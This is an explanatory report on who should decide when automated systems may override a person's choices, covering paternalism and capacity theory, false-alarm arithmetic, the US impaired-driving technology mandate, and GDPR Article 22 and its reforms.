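# Who should decide when automated systems may override a person's autonomy

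## What an override is and who can be given the power to decide

Automated systems can increasingly stop people from doing what they have chosen to do. A car can stay immobile because a sensor has detected alcohol on the driver's breath, a bank's software can hold a transfer that the customer has confirmed twice, and a care-home door can stay locked when a resident with dementia walks up to it. The purpose is usually to protect the person or somebody else. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about such interference long before software carried it out, mostly in connection with doctors, asylums and the criminal law, and most of their concepts apply to machines with little change. But one program can monitor millions of people at once, and somebody has to decide which of its warnings are good enough to justify overriding a person's choice.

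### Autonomy, and what counts as overriding it

Autonomy is a person's ability and right to run their own life by their own decisions. Engineers use the word differently, calling a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because nobody steers it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, distinguish the two senses. On their account, human autonomy also requires the ability to weigh reasons and refuse an impulse, and everyone else has a duty to respect it. That duty is weighty, but a weightier one can defeat it. Violations also vary in seriousness. In an example they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor, restricting a religious practice is a grave matter, while a red light barely affects a driver's autonomy.

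An override is an act that blocks, replaces or undoes a person's own choice without their agreement at the time. The person need not have objected, because they may not know that anything has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of a husband who swaps his sleeping pills for cough medicine so that his wife, who has neither consented nor refused, cannot use them to harm herself.

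Advice and persuasion fall outside the definition because the person still chooses. John Stuart Mill made the same distinction in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that other people may reason with a man, persuade him or beg him, but have no right to compel him. Default settings also fall outside the definition. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call them nudges, meaning designs that predictably change what people choose without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. For example, an employer nudges staff by automatically enrolling them in a pension plan they can easily leave.

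A banking app can contain advice, defaults and overrides. A message that a payment looks like a scam is advice. A daily limit that the customer can raise in the settings is a default. A refusal to send the money, whatever the customer replies, is an override.

The line between a default and an override is less clear when the default is hard to change. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that every increase in the cost of alcohol through taxes is a prohibition for those who cannot pay it. By the same reasoning, a default that takes four phone calls and a visit to a branch to change is an override for anyone too ill to manage them.

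### Capacity, one decision at a time

Respecting a person's choice presupposes that they were able to make it. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that nearly all theorists accept as necessary: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that the facts apply to oneself, and reasoning from them. Appreciation is the least obvious of these. The entry describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who can repeat what her surgeons have told her, including that she may die without an amputation, but does not believe it applies to her and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

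The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, has a similar list. A person lacks capacity in a matter if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* explain that someone may therefore lack capacity in one matter but not in another, and may lack it only temporarily.

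A person's ability to decide should be judged separately for each decision, at the time it has to be made. Decisions differ in difficulty, so someone who cannot follow the terms of a mortgage may still know which of two daughters should hold the house keys. Ability also changes, as when a sedative wears off or a patient with dementia returns from a strange ward to a familiar room. Clinicians used to come close to judging a person once for all decisions, with general tests such as counting backwards from 100 in sevens, but a single verdict would take away decisions that the person can still make. The verdict on each decision has to be yes or no, even if the underlying abilities come in degrees, because somebody must have the final say.

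An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. A dialysis patient who stops treatment and accepts death may be reasoning well from values that most patients do not share. Under the Act, everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and nobody may infer incapacity merely from age, appearance, a medical condition or behaviour. Before treating someone as unable to decide, helpers must take all practicable steps to help them do so, an idea close to supported decision-making (help that lets a person make their own decision). Automated detection can easily conflict with these rules. Software breaks them if it treats a customer's age or diagnosis as proof of incapacity, and many warning systems rely on unusual behaviour, which is also common among people with capacity.

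Philosophers disagree about whether the standard for decision-making capacity should rise with the stakes. Suppose a treatment is safe and the patient will die without it. Some hold that refusing it requires more ability than accepting it, because a mistaken refusal does far more harm. Critics answer that a person's ability does not change with the consequences. A cook who succeeds with nine omelettes in ten is just as good when a place at chef school depends on the next one. The critics seem right about ability, but the demand for protection does rise with the stakes, so a finding of incapacity in a high-risk case may already include a judgement about harm.

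### Harm to others, and harm to oneself

Mill's harm principle holds that society may exercise power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." For example, he thought the law should not interfere with ordinary drunkenness, but may penalise a man for getting drunk again if he has been convicted of violence while drunk, because his drunkenness endangers other people.

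Mill did not apply the principle to children, to anyone who still needs the care of others, or to whole societies that he considered "backward". Few readers would defend that last exception now, and it shows how easily the group of people considered unable to choose for themselves can grow.

Paternalism, which Mill attacked, means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Joel Feinberg began a long effort to work out which forms of it a liberal could accept. His early rule, quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, lets the state prevent self-harming conduct only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. This is soft paternalism, and the standard example comes from Mill. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by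 may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If he already knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him go.

Hard paternalism goes further and protects competent adults even from fully informed and voluntary choices. For example, a helmet law applies even to a motorcyclist who has read the accident statistics and still prefers to ride without a helmet.

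The distinction depends on what counts as voluntary. In Feinberg's mature view, as Richard Arneson describes it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, coercion, a mistake of fact, an unsuitable emotional state, faulty reasoning or haste can each make a choice less than fully voluntary. A choice should be protected if it is voluntary enough, and the larger and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. Stopping a customer from wiring her savings to a fraudster she believes is a police officer is soft paternalism, because she is acting on a mistake of fact. Stopping a customer who knows the odds from betting the same sum on a horse is hard paternalism. Feinberg's test concerns the quality of the choice when it is made, so later approval does not turn hard paternalism into soft or justify an override, even if most people come to approve within a year.

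Mill allowed the passer-by to use force only because the bridge was certain to be unsafe. When harm was possible but not certain, he thought that the person alone could judge whether the risk was worth running, and that others should warn him but not force him to stop, unless he was a child, delirious, or too agitated to reflect. Automated systems can almost never predict harm with certainty, so a strict follower of Mill would let them warn people about risks to themselves and do very little else.

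### How sure is sure enough?

Most people are less strict than Mill, and accept some overrides on a probability. Decision theory offers a way to say how high the probability must be. Let p be the probability that an override is justified, H the harm that a justified override prevents, and W the wrong that an unjustified one does. Holding back has an expected cost of pH. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Overriding is the better bet when pH > (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

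p > W / (H + W)

If the harm is four times as bad as the wrong, H = 4W, the threshold is W/5W, or 0.2, so a chance of harm just above one in five is enough. The threshold is much higher if the wrong is worse than the harm. Criminal lawyers often say that convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, which gives 10/11, or about 91%. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, traces that calculation to the legal scholar John Kaplan in 1967 and examines its use for preventive sanctions, which are imposed on people for what they might do. The law expresses such thresholds in words, as standards of proof, which do not always match the arithmetic. Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, calculated a minimum probability of reoffending for confining sex offenders, on assumptions that favoured the government, and found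 that only one of twenty American jurisdictions required anything close to it.

For a soft paternalist, an override is justified only if the danger is real and the choice is not voluntary enough, so p is the probability that both are true. If each has a probability of one half and the two are independent, p is one quarter.

The other concerns how H is defined. Jellema reports a standard criticism of Kaplan's formula, that it includes the two possible errors but omits the two correct outcomes. Even a justified override does some harm, since a patient whom confinement saves still loses weeks of freedom. H should therefore be the net gain from overriding when the danger is real, and W the net loss when it is not. On one set of values that Jellema works through, with a false conviction still ten times worse than a false acquittal, this correction lowers the threshold for conviction from 91% to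 83%.

A deeper objection is that rights should not be part of this calculation at all. On a Kantian view, overruling an adult's decision about their own life treats them as a means to their own good, and no amount of prevented harm makes up for that. Feinberg held that a person's life belongs to them alone, even if they risk it rashly. He gave harm that a person voluntarily accepts no weight at all as a reason for criminal prohibition.

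Arneson replies that any right can be infringed a little or a lot, and that the good at stake can be enormous. A seat-belt rule and a theocracy's rules for daily life both interfere for people's own good, but not to the same degree. He concludes that refusing ever to trade a right for such a good is fanaticism. That seems too quick a verdict on hard paternalism, where the person has understood the risk and taken it, and an outsider's estimate of H replaces their own. But the objection to trading has much less force when the doubt is about facts. Someone who thinks it always wrong to override a voluntary choice still has to act without knowing whether this choice is voluntary. If they demanded certainty first, which amounts to making W infinite, they would have to let the man on the bridge fall whenever there was the slightest chance that he knew of the danger.

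### Most alarms are false

An alarm is evidence of danger, and usually much weaker evidence than the accuracy of the system suggests. Let b be the share of people who are really in danger, s the share of those people whom the system catches, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are true = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

If 1 person in 1,000 is in danger, a group of 100,000 people includes 100 who are. A system that catches 95% of people in danger and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 95 of those 100, along with 999 of the other 99,900. About 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct.

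In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) imagined a test for future killers that is wrong about 5% of killers and 5% of harmless people. If 100 people in a population of 100,000 would kill, the test would pick out 95 of them, along with 4,995 harmless people. They asked how a legal system that would rather free ten guilty men than punish one innocent could lock up more than fifty harmless people for each dangerous one.

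When H = 4W, the threshold is 20%, so an alarm that is true 9% of the time does not reach it. Acting on the alarm alone makes sense only if the harm is more than about ten and a half times as bad as the wrong. A brief hold on a payment might meet this condition because W is so small, which is much like Feinberg's idea of intervening temporarily to find out more. Confining someone to a locked ward for months would need far better evidence.

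A larger share of alarms will be true if the system monitors only a group at higher risk. If 1 person in 50 in that group is in danger, about two thirds of the same system's alarms are true. Livermore and his co-authors saw a drawback in singling out a group. They worried most that society used prediction only on the mentally ill and left alone other groups whose members were statistically more dangerous. Having a reviewer check each alarm also helps. If the reviewer confirms nine in ten of the true alarms and mistakenly confirms one in ten of the false ones, 46% of the confirmed alarms are true. This assumes that the reviewer examines each alarm and does not give way to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

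### Who takes the second look

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that present AI systems are not moral agents and so cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. Designers, operators and users have the duty to meet the norms for how such systems ought to be. Because a machine cannot carry the responsibility, people must hold the power to override, and there are three main options for who they could be.

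Human review is a check by a person, before or after the system acts, with the power to change the outcome. Its main advantage over a court is speed. At five minutes each, one reviewer could get through the 1,094 alarms above in a little over two working weeks, while a court that spent half a day on each would need 547 days. A reviewer may also know the person. A nurse, for example, may already know that the resident whose sensor has gone off walks the same corridor every afternoon. That advantage is lost when the reviewer is a stranger in a company's office, and a reviewer the company pays is hardly neutral about the company's liability.

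A specialised institution, such as a tribunal, a panel or an authorising agency, is a body other than an ordinary court that decides one kind of case. The argument for using one is that its members can include experts, such as doctors or fraud investigators, and that after several hundred similar cases they have a sense of what is ordinary and some chance of treating like cases alike. But as the cases become familiar, members can also start to decide them by routine.

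The case for letting a court decide is that a judge answers to neither the system's operator nor the family, and can order both to stop. But courts are slow and expensive, and many people never reach one. A doctor's finding of incapacity, for instance, generally carries legal authority until someone challenges it in court.

Any of the three may be blamed for what a person does after release, but they seldom learn that they have confined someone harmless. Livermore and colleagues observed in 1968 that hospital psychiatrists and the courts that committed patients both tended to protect themselves by holding patients until every possibility of danger had passed.

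Legal systems combine the arrangements according to how serious and how urgent the override is. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer may act alone if they have taken reasonable steps to check the person's capacity and reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. Restraint must also be necessary to prevent harm to the person and proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm, which is roughly what the threshold formula expresses. Depriving someone of their liberty requires a court decision or a formal authorisation, although life-sustaining treatment and other vital acts can go ahead while the court considers the question.

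Two alternatives avoid deciding each case individually. One is a rule fixed in advance, such as a ban on swimming when no lifeguard is on duty. Everyone can know the rule beforehand, and nobody can apply it with favouritism. But it stops champion swimmers as well as novices, and whoever wrote the rule is the one who really decides.

The other is the person's advance consent, which is agreement to a later override under stated conditions. A gambler might ask a betting site to refuse his money next month, whatever he says then. The refusal is still an override, but he has authorized it, and Feinberg's account of autonomy allows a past voluntary choice to bind a present one. Mill set a limit by holding that a contract of slavery is void, because a person cannot use freedom to give up all future freedom. The Act sets a more practical limit by letting an adult with capacity who gives someone else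 a lasting power of attorney revoke it at any time while capacity lasts.

It can then be difficult to decide whether to follow a person's earlier directive or what they care about now. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things, even when they can no longer work out how to pursue them, and that what they care about now should count for more than an earlier directive.

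### Safeguards

Whoever decides will sometimes be wrong. Seven safeguards determine how soon anyone notices a mistake and what the person overridden can do about it. Any override can be judged by which of these safeguards it has.

- Notice. The person learns that an override has happened or is about to, and who is responsible. A payment that silently fails gives the customer nothing to contest.
- A hearing. The person can give their side before the decision becomes final. This is often the cheapest way to expose a false alarm.
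- An independent decider, who did not build the system and has no stake in the result.
- Reasons, specific enough to answer. "Unusual activity" is not. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, treat the difficulty of contesting the results of machine-learning models as evidence that developers have yet to take users' autonomy seriously in practice.
- An appeal to someone other than the first decision-maker, who can reverse the decision.
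- A time limit, after which the override lapses unless somebody justifies it afresh. Long overrides need periodic review, a new decision at fixed intervals.
- A route to restoration, the return of control to the person. Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone judging a person's best interests must consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity, and when.

In an emergency, notice and a hearing may have to wait until after the override. The time limit should then be hours or days at most, and the decision-maker should have to request any extension.

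## Cars that refuse to drive: a rule fixed in advance

A car that checks its driver for alcohol has to act within seconds, often with nobody around to review the result. Whoever wrote the rule for when the car refuses to drive made the decision years earlier. In the United States, Congress has ordered such a rule for every new passenger car, but it does not exist yet.

### What Congress ordered

Under Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, the Secretary of Transportation must issue a safety standard requiring technology against drunk and impaired driving. The provision is named after the Abbas family of Michigan. A driver with almost four times the legal blood-alcohol limit killed five of them in 2019, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*.

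The statute allows two kinds of system, or a combination. One monitors how a person drives and identifies whether they "may be impaired". The other measures the driver's blood alcohol and detects whether it has reached 0.08 grams per decilitre. Either must "prevent or limit" the car's operation, and must work without the driver having to do anything. The blood-alcohol system applies the same limit that police already enforce. "May be impaired" is a much looser standard, which a tired or ill driver could also meet.

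The final rule was due on 15 November 2024. By then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, had issued only an advance notice, which asks the public for information before the agency proposes anything. The statute allows an extension of up to three years and requires annual reports on the delay. NHTSA sent one in December 2024 and another fourteen months later. The second, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (NHTSA, 2026), gives immature technology as the main reason for the delay and sets no date for a rule. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) noted that there was still no proposed rule in late October. Once a rule is issued, carmakers get two to three years to comply, according to *The Ultimate Solution to Impaired Driving Is Within Reach* (Streetsblog USA, 2023), so a rule issued on the last permitted day would not bind them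 before late 2029.

Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule sooner. On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off the rule's funding (Hoodline, *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan*, 2026). In April another Republican, Roy, proposed repealing section 24220 outright (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to add a ban on implementing the section to a spending bill, while keeping money for research (*Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). Both chambers must agree to the ban, and Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October.

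### How the car would know, and what it would do

A breath sensor draws in air from around the driver and measures how much infrared light the alcohol in it absorbs. It also measures carbon dioxide to estimate how much the cabin air has diluted the driver's breath. A touch sensor, built into the start button for instance, shines infrared light into a fingertip and estimates blood alcohol from the light that comes back. NHTSA and a non-profit coalition, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, have been developing both since 2008. Several states are testing the breath sensor in their own vehicles, but that version isn't passive, because the driver has to direct a breath at it. NHTSA knows of no car in production that can passively measure whether a driver has reached 0.08.

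Camera systems infer impairment from eye movements and facial features rather than measuring alcohol. They sometimes also use data from the car, such as whether it is drifting within its lane. Most camera systems on the market are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness.

If a sensor detects alcohol before the car has moved, the obvious response is to prevent or limit its movement. Once the car is on the road, it is unclear what the system should do, because stopping dead in a motorway lane may itself cause a crash. NHTSA is still studying the alternatives, including new designs of dashboard warning light.

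### How many sober drivers would it stop?

NHTSA cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year, and an official health estimate that they drove while impaired by alcohol 127 million times in 2020. The estimates cover different years and the second is rough, but together they suggest that about one trip in 1,800 has an alcohol-impaired driver.

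Suppose a system correctly classifies 99.9% of impaired drivers and 99.9% of sober ones. By the false-alarm formula, it would stop about 348,000 impaired drivers and 622,000 sober ones a day, so only 36% of the drivers it stopped would be impaired. NHTSA uses the same accuracy as an example and expects "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That estimate looks too low, because a thousandth of 227 billion annual trips is 227 million, and the agency does not show how it reached the smaller number. The agency also says it knows of no technology whose makers claim accuracy close to 99.9%.

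Whether 36% is good enough depends on what each kind of error costs. NHTSA estimates that deaths in alcohol-related crashes cost society about $165 billion in 2023. That is about $1,300 for each of 127 million impaired trips, which is a crude estimate of the harm a justified override prevents. It is too low because it leaves out injuries, but it also overstates the benefit by assuming that every blocked driver gives up on driving. The table shows how much a mistaken stop could cost the sober driver, on average, before the rule did more harm than good. Every row assumes that the system catches 99.9% of impaired drivers.

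| Sober trips stopped by mistake | Sober drivers stopped per day | Share of alarms that are true | Break-even cost of a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.2 million | 5% | $73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 622,000 | 36% | $730 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62,000 | 85% | $7,300 |

At an error rate of one in 100, a taxi fare and a missed hour of work per mistake are enough to outweigh the rule's benefits. At one in 10,000, the average mistake would have to cost $7,300, which seems implausible. Yet the carmakers' trade association, quoted in The Independent, used the one in 10,000 rate when it told regulators in 2024 that the technology needed much more research, because thousands of sober drivers a day could be unable to drive. That number is real, but it can't show whether the rule is worthwhile without a comparison to the number of drunk drivers stopped.

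Averages hide the worst cases. The Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech* reports that Keith Self, a Texas congressman, asks people to imagine a woman fleeing an attacker in a car that will not start, or an injured farmer whose truck locks him out. The average cost of a mistaken stop can include such cases. If one mistaken stop in 100,000 led to a death, then at the roughly $14.1 million that NHTSA assigns to a death, the average would rise by $141. The system's benefits would still outweigh its costs if it wrongly stopped one sober driver in 1,000, but not if it wrongly stopped one in 100. The average would be no comfort to the woman in Self's example, though, and nobody knows how often a mistaken stop would lead to a death.

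Section 24220 requires no appeal, no human review and no deadline for unlocking the car, as Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* (2026) complains. A sober driver stopped by mistake could try again, hand the keys to a sober passenger or call the police. A complaint to the manufacturer would take days. If errors were independent, a second reading a minute later would cut the number of sober drivers stopped from 622,000 a day to about 620. But the same cause will often spoil both readings, such as a passenger who has been drinking or a medical condition that affects how the driver's eyes move.

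NHTSA could build a remedy into the standard. The words "prevent or limit" seem to allow a retest and an emergency mode in which the car can travel slowly to a safe place. They might also allow a graded response, in which a car could limit its speed for a driver who measures 0.08 and not move at all for one who measures 0.30. This could help because the agency finds that today's sensors make too many errors, particularly around the legal limit.

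### The same device on a court's order

Thousands of American drivers have cars that will not start when they have been drinking. An alcohol interlock is a breathalyser connected to the ignition, and the driver has to blow into it before setting off. A court typically orders one after a drink-driving conviction, though in some states the licensing authority can impose it. The convicted driver has had a hearing, a prosecutor has had to prove the offence, and the order ends on a known date. Mill made a similar exception to his defence of liberty for men already convicted of drunken violence.

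The best evidence that interlocks reduce repeat offending comes from two randomised trials in Maryland, where the licensing authority imposed the restriction. Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offences, all eligible to get their licences back, to either a year with an interlock restriction or the usual treatment programme. The restriction cut the risk of a new alcohol traffic violation during that year by about 65%, but the benefit did not last after the restriction ended. In the second trial, Rauch and colleagues (2011) assigned 1,927 drivers and kept the restriction in place for two years. The risk was 36% lower during those years and 26% lower in the following two. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the interlock drivers were simply more careful to begin with. However, the trials missed any drunk driving that the authorities did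 not detect.

Campaigners often cite the number of times interlocks stop a car from starting. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) reports that interlocks blocked more than 336,000 attempts in 2025 (Walford, 2026, *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*). One driver can account for several attempts in a night, so this figure doesn't measure how many people stopped offending. It does give an idea of scale, since there are 127 million impaired trips a year, or about 380 for every blocked attempt. Interlocks can't stop drivers whom no court has convicted yet, which is the strongest reason for putting sensors in every car.

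### A rule that the driver can overrule

The European Union requires a less forceful device, intelligent speed assistance, in all cars newly registered since July 2024 (Regulation 2019/2144). The system determines the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, from map data or from both. When the driver exceeds the limit, the car sounds or vibrates a warning, pushes back against the accelerator pedal or reduces engine power. The driver can always press harder to keep speeding, and can switch the system off until the next time the car starts. Depending on the version, this report classes the system as advice or a default, not an override.

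This arrangement limits the harm from errors. If the camera picks up a 50 sign meant for the exit lane, the driver sees the mistake and keeps going. It would work badly for alcohol, because drinking would have affected the judgement of the person deciding whether to ignore the machine, and many drunk drivers are sure that they are fine. For alcohol, the same regulation instead requires new cars to have a standard connection for an interlock, and national law determines which drivers have to use one.

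### Should one rule bind everyone?

Supporters of the American mandate mainly cite the number of deaths. MADD's *10 Things to Know About the Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision* claims that each month of delay means more than 1,000 preventable deaths. That is roughly the total for all crashes involving a drunk driver (NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023), so the claim holds only if the technology never fails and every car has it. Old cars stay in use for many years, so the early benefits would be much smaller. Still, a system that prevented a quarter of those deaths would save about 3,100 people a year.

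The other argument for a fixed rule is equal treatment. A sensor applies the same limit to every driver, and no police officer chooses whom to pull over. A rule for all drivers also avoids singling out one group, which worried Livermore and colleagues. But the errors may affect some drivers more than others. Blaze Media lists fatigue, prescription drugs, diabetes and neurological disorders among the things that could trigger an alert, and names shift workers and carers among those most at risk. If so, a rule that looks neutral would repeatedly strand the same few people. MADD, quoted in the Dallas Observer, says the law affects only those who choose to drive drunk or high, but that cannot be true of any system that makes mistakes.

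Massie objects that the dashboard becomes "your judge, your jury, and your executioner." His example is a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and whose car then shuts down. This is a good objection to systems that judge people by how they drive, because swerving has many innocent causes. It is weaker against a breath or touch sensor, which tests a matter of fact, the alcohol in the driver's blood at that moment. But the driver has no way to dispute the reading. The public could comment beforehand, and NHTSA received more than 3,000 comments on its advance notice, but people commenting in 2024 could not know that a sensor would misread them in 2030.

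Congress also left others to make the hardest choice, which is how many sober drivers a car may stop for each drunk one. NHTSA has not yet decided how accurate the technology must be, and carmakers may end up choosing between a fingertip sensor and a camera. Members of the House have voted for and against the scheme, but not on the error rate that would determine whether it is tolerable.

The law calls for a system inside the car that reacts to its own readings, but the most popular fear is of remote control. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has said that the law would let the government control people's cars, and critics call the technology a "kill switch". Even Fix, who opposes the mandate, concedes that it creates no remote-control switch. Scott Perry, a congressman who backed Massie, argues more carefully in Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* that once a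 car can shut itself down, letting the government do it remotely is not a big technological step. Supporters reply that the technology involves no data sharing, and Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) adds that such cameras generally do not store their images. These are descriptions of current designs and intentions, and section 24220 itself does not address data collection. NHTSA could make them obligations by requiring that the system accept no outside commands and delete its readings after each trip.

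## The legal right to have a person review an automated decision

The American car mandate gives a stranded driver no right to have a person check the sensor's result. European law has provided such a right for many other automated decisions since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect. Article 22 of the GDPR covers organisations that use personal data to make important decisions about people by machine alone. It can apply to a bank that freezes an account or a ride-hailing platform that locks out a driver. The article regulates who makes the decision, but it contains no test for when an override is justified and no standard of proof.

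According to *The right to human decision* (2026), bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population, including China, the United States and the African Union, have endorsed some version of this right. The paper distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Article 22 of the GDPR starts with a ban on machines deciding alone, and mostly gives people a right to contest the decision when an exception applies.

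### When Article 22 applies

The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but an organisation can't avoid it by having someone approve decisions without considering them. Guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators (2018) require the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber pointed to staff who had looked at the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

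The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A frozen bank account would surely qualify. A ten-minute hold on a payment probably would not, unless the payment was a house deposit due that afternoon.

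An organisation may take such a decision by machine alone only under one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. The preamble recommends human intervention in those cases too, but the preamble is not binding on its own. This gap matters for overrides because the preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law might authorise.

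The human reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two months if the case is complex, and Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime. A month's wait may be tolerable for someone refused a phone contract, but not for someone whose wages are in a frozen account. The person affected can also complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, which are both independent of the organisation but unlikely to be quick.

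### Two rulings on credit scores

When two organisations are involved in a decision, it can be unclear which of them made it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

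In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody could properly explain the score to the applicant, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person never objects.

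The reasoning extends beyond credit. If a company sells risk scores to care homes and the staff nearly always act on them, the score may count as the decision, even if a staff member signs the form. But the court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". The referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. It is harder to say what should happen when a lender overrules the score in one case out of five.

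The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, proposes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Its example is an algorithm that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the algorithm.

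The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned explanations. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

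A bank that holds a payment might explain that the money was going to an account opened last week and that it would have let through anything under €500. An honest customer could respond to that explanation, but a fraudster could use it to avoid the hold by sending €499, so banks will have a legitimate reason to keep some explanations vague.

### What is changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have loosened the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a bank may struggle to rely on the exception if its staff could have assessed the application themselves. Under the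 Commission's text, it would not have mattered whether a human could have made the decision.

EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments partly agreed. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts into the preamble. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, called that point the Commission's most useful clarification and regretted its removal from the binding text. The removal may matter less than it seems, because judges use preambles to interpret the articles.

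None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A draft report from two European Parliament committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts its own position. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU leaders aim to finish by the end of 2027. Until then, the original Article 22 remains in force.

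The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as one from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the person, lets them make representations, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result.

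The old kind of restriction still applies to decisions that rely entirely or partly on special category data, which includes health data. An override based on a dementia diagnosis therefore falls under the stricter rule, while one based on unusual spending generally does not. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains that a decision still counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, consulted on draft guidance about the new rules until 29 May 2026.

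Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it gives no rights to the person affected. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

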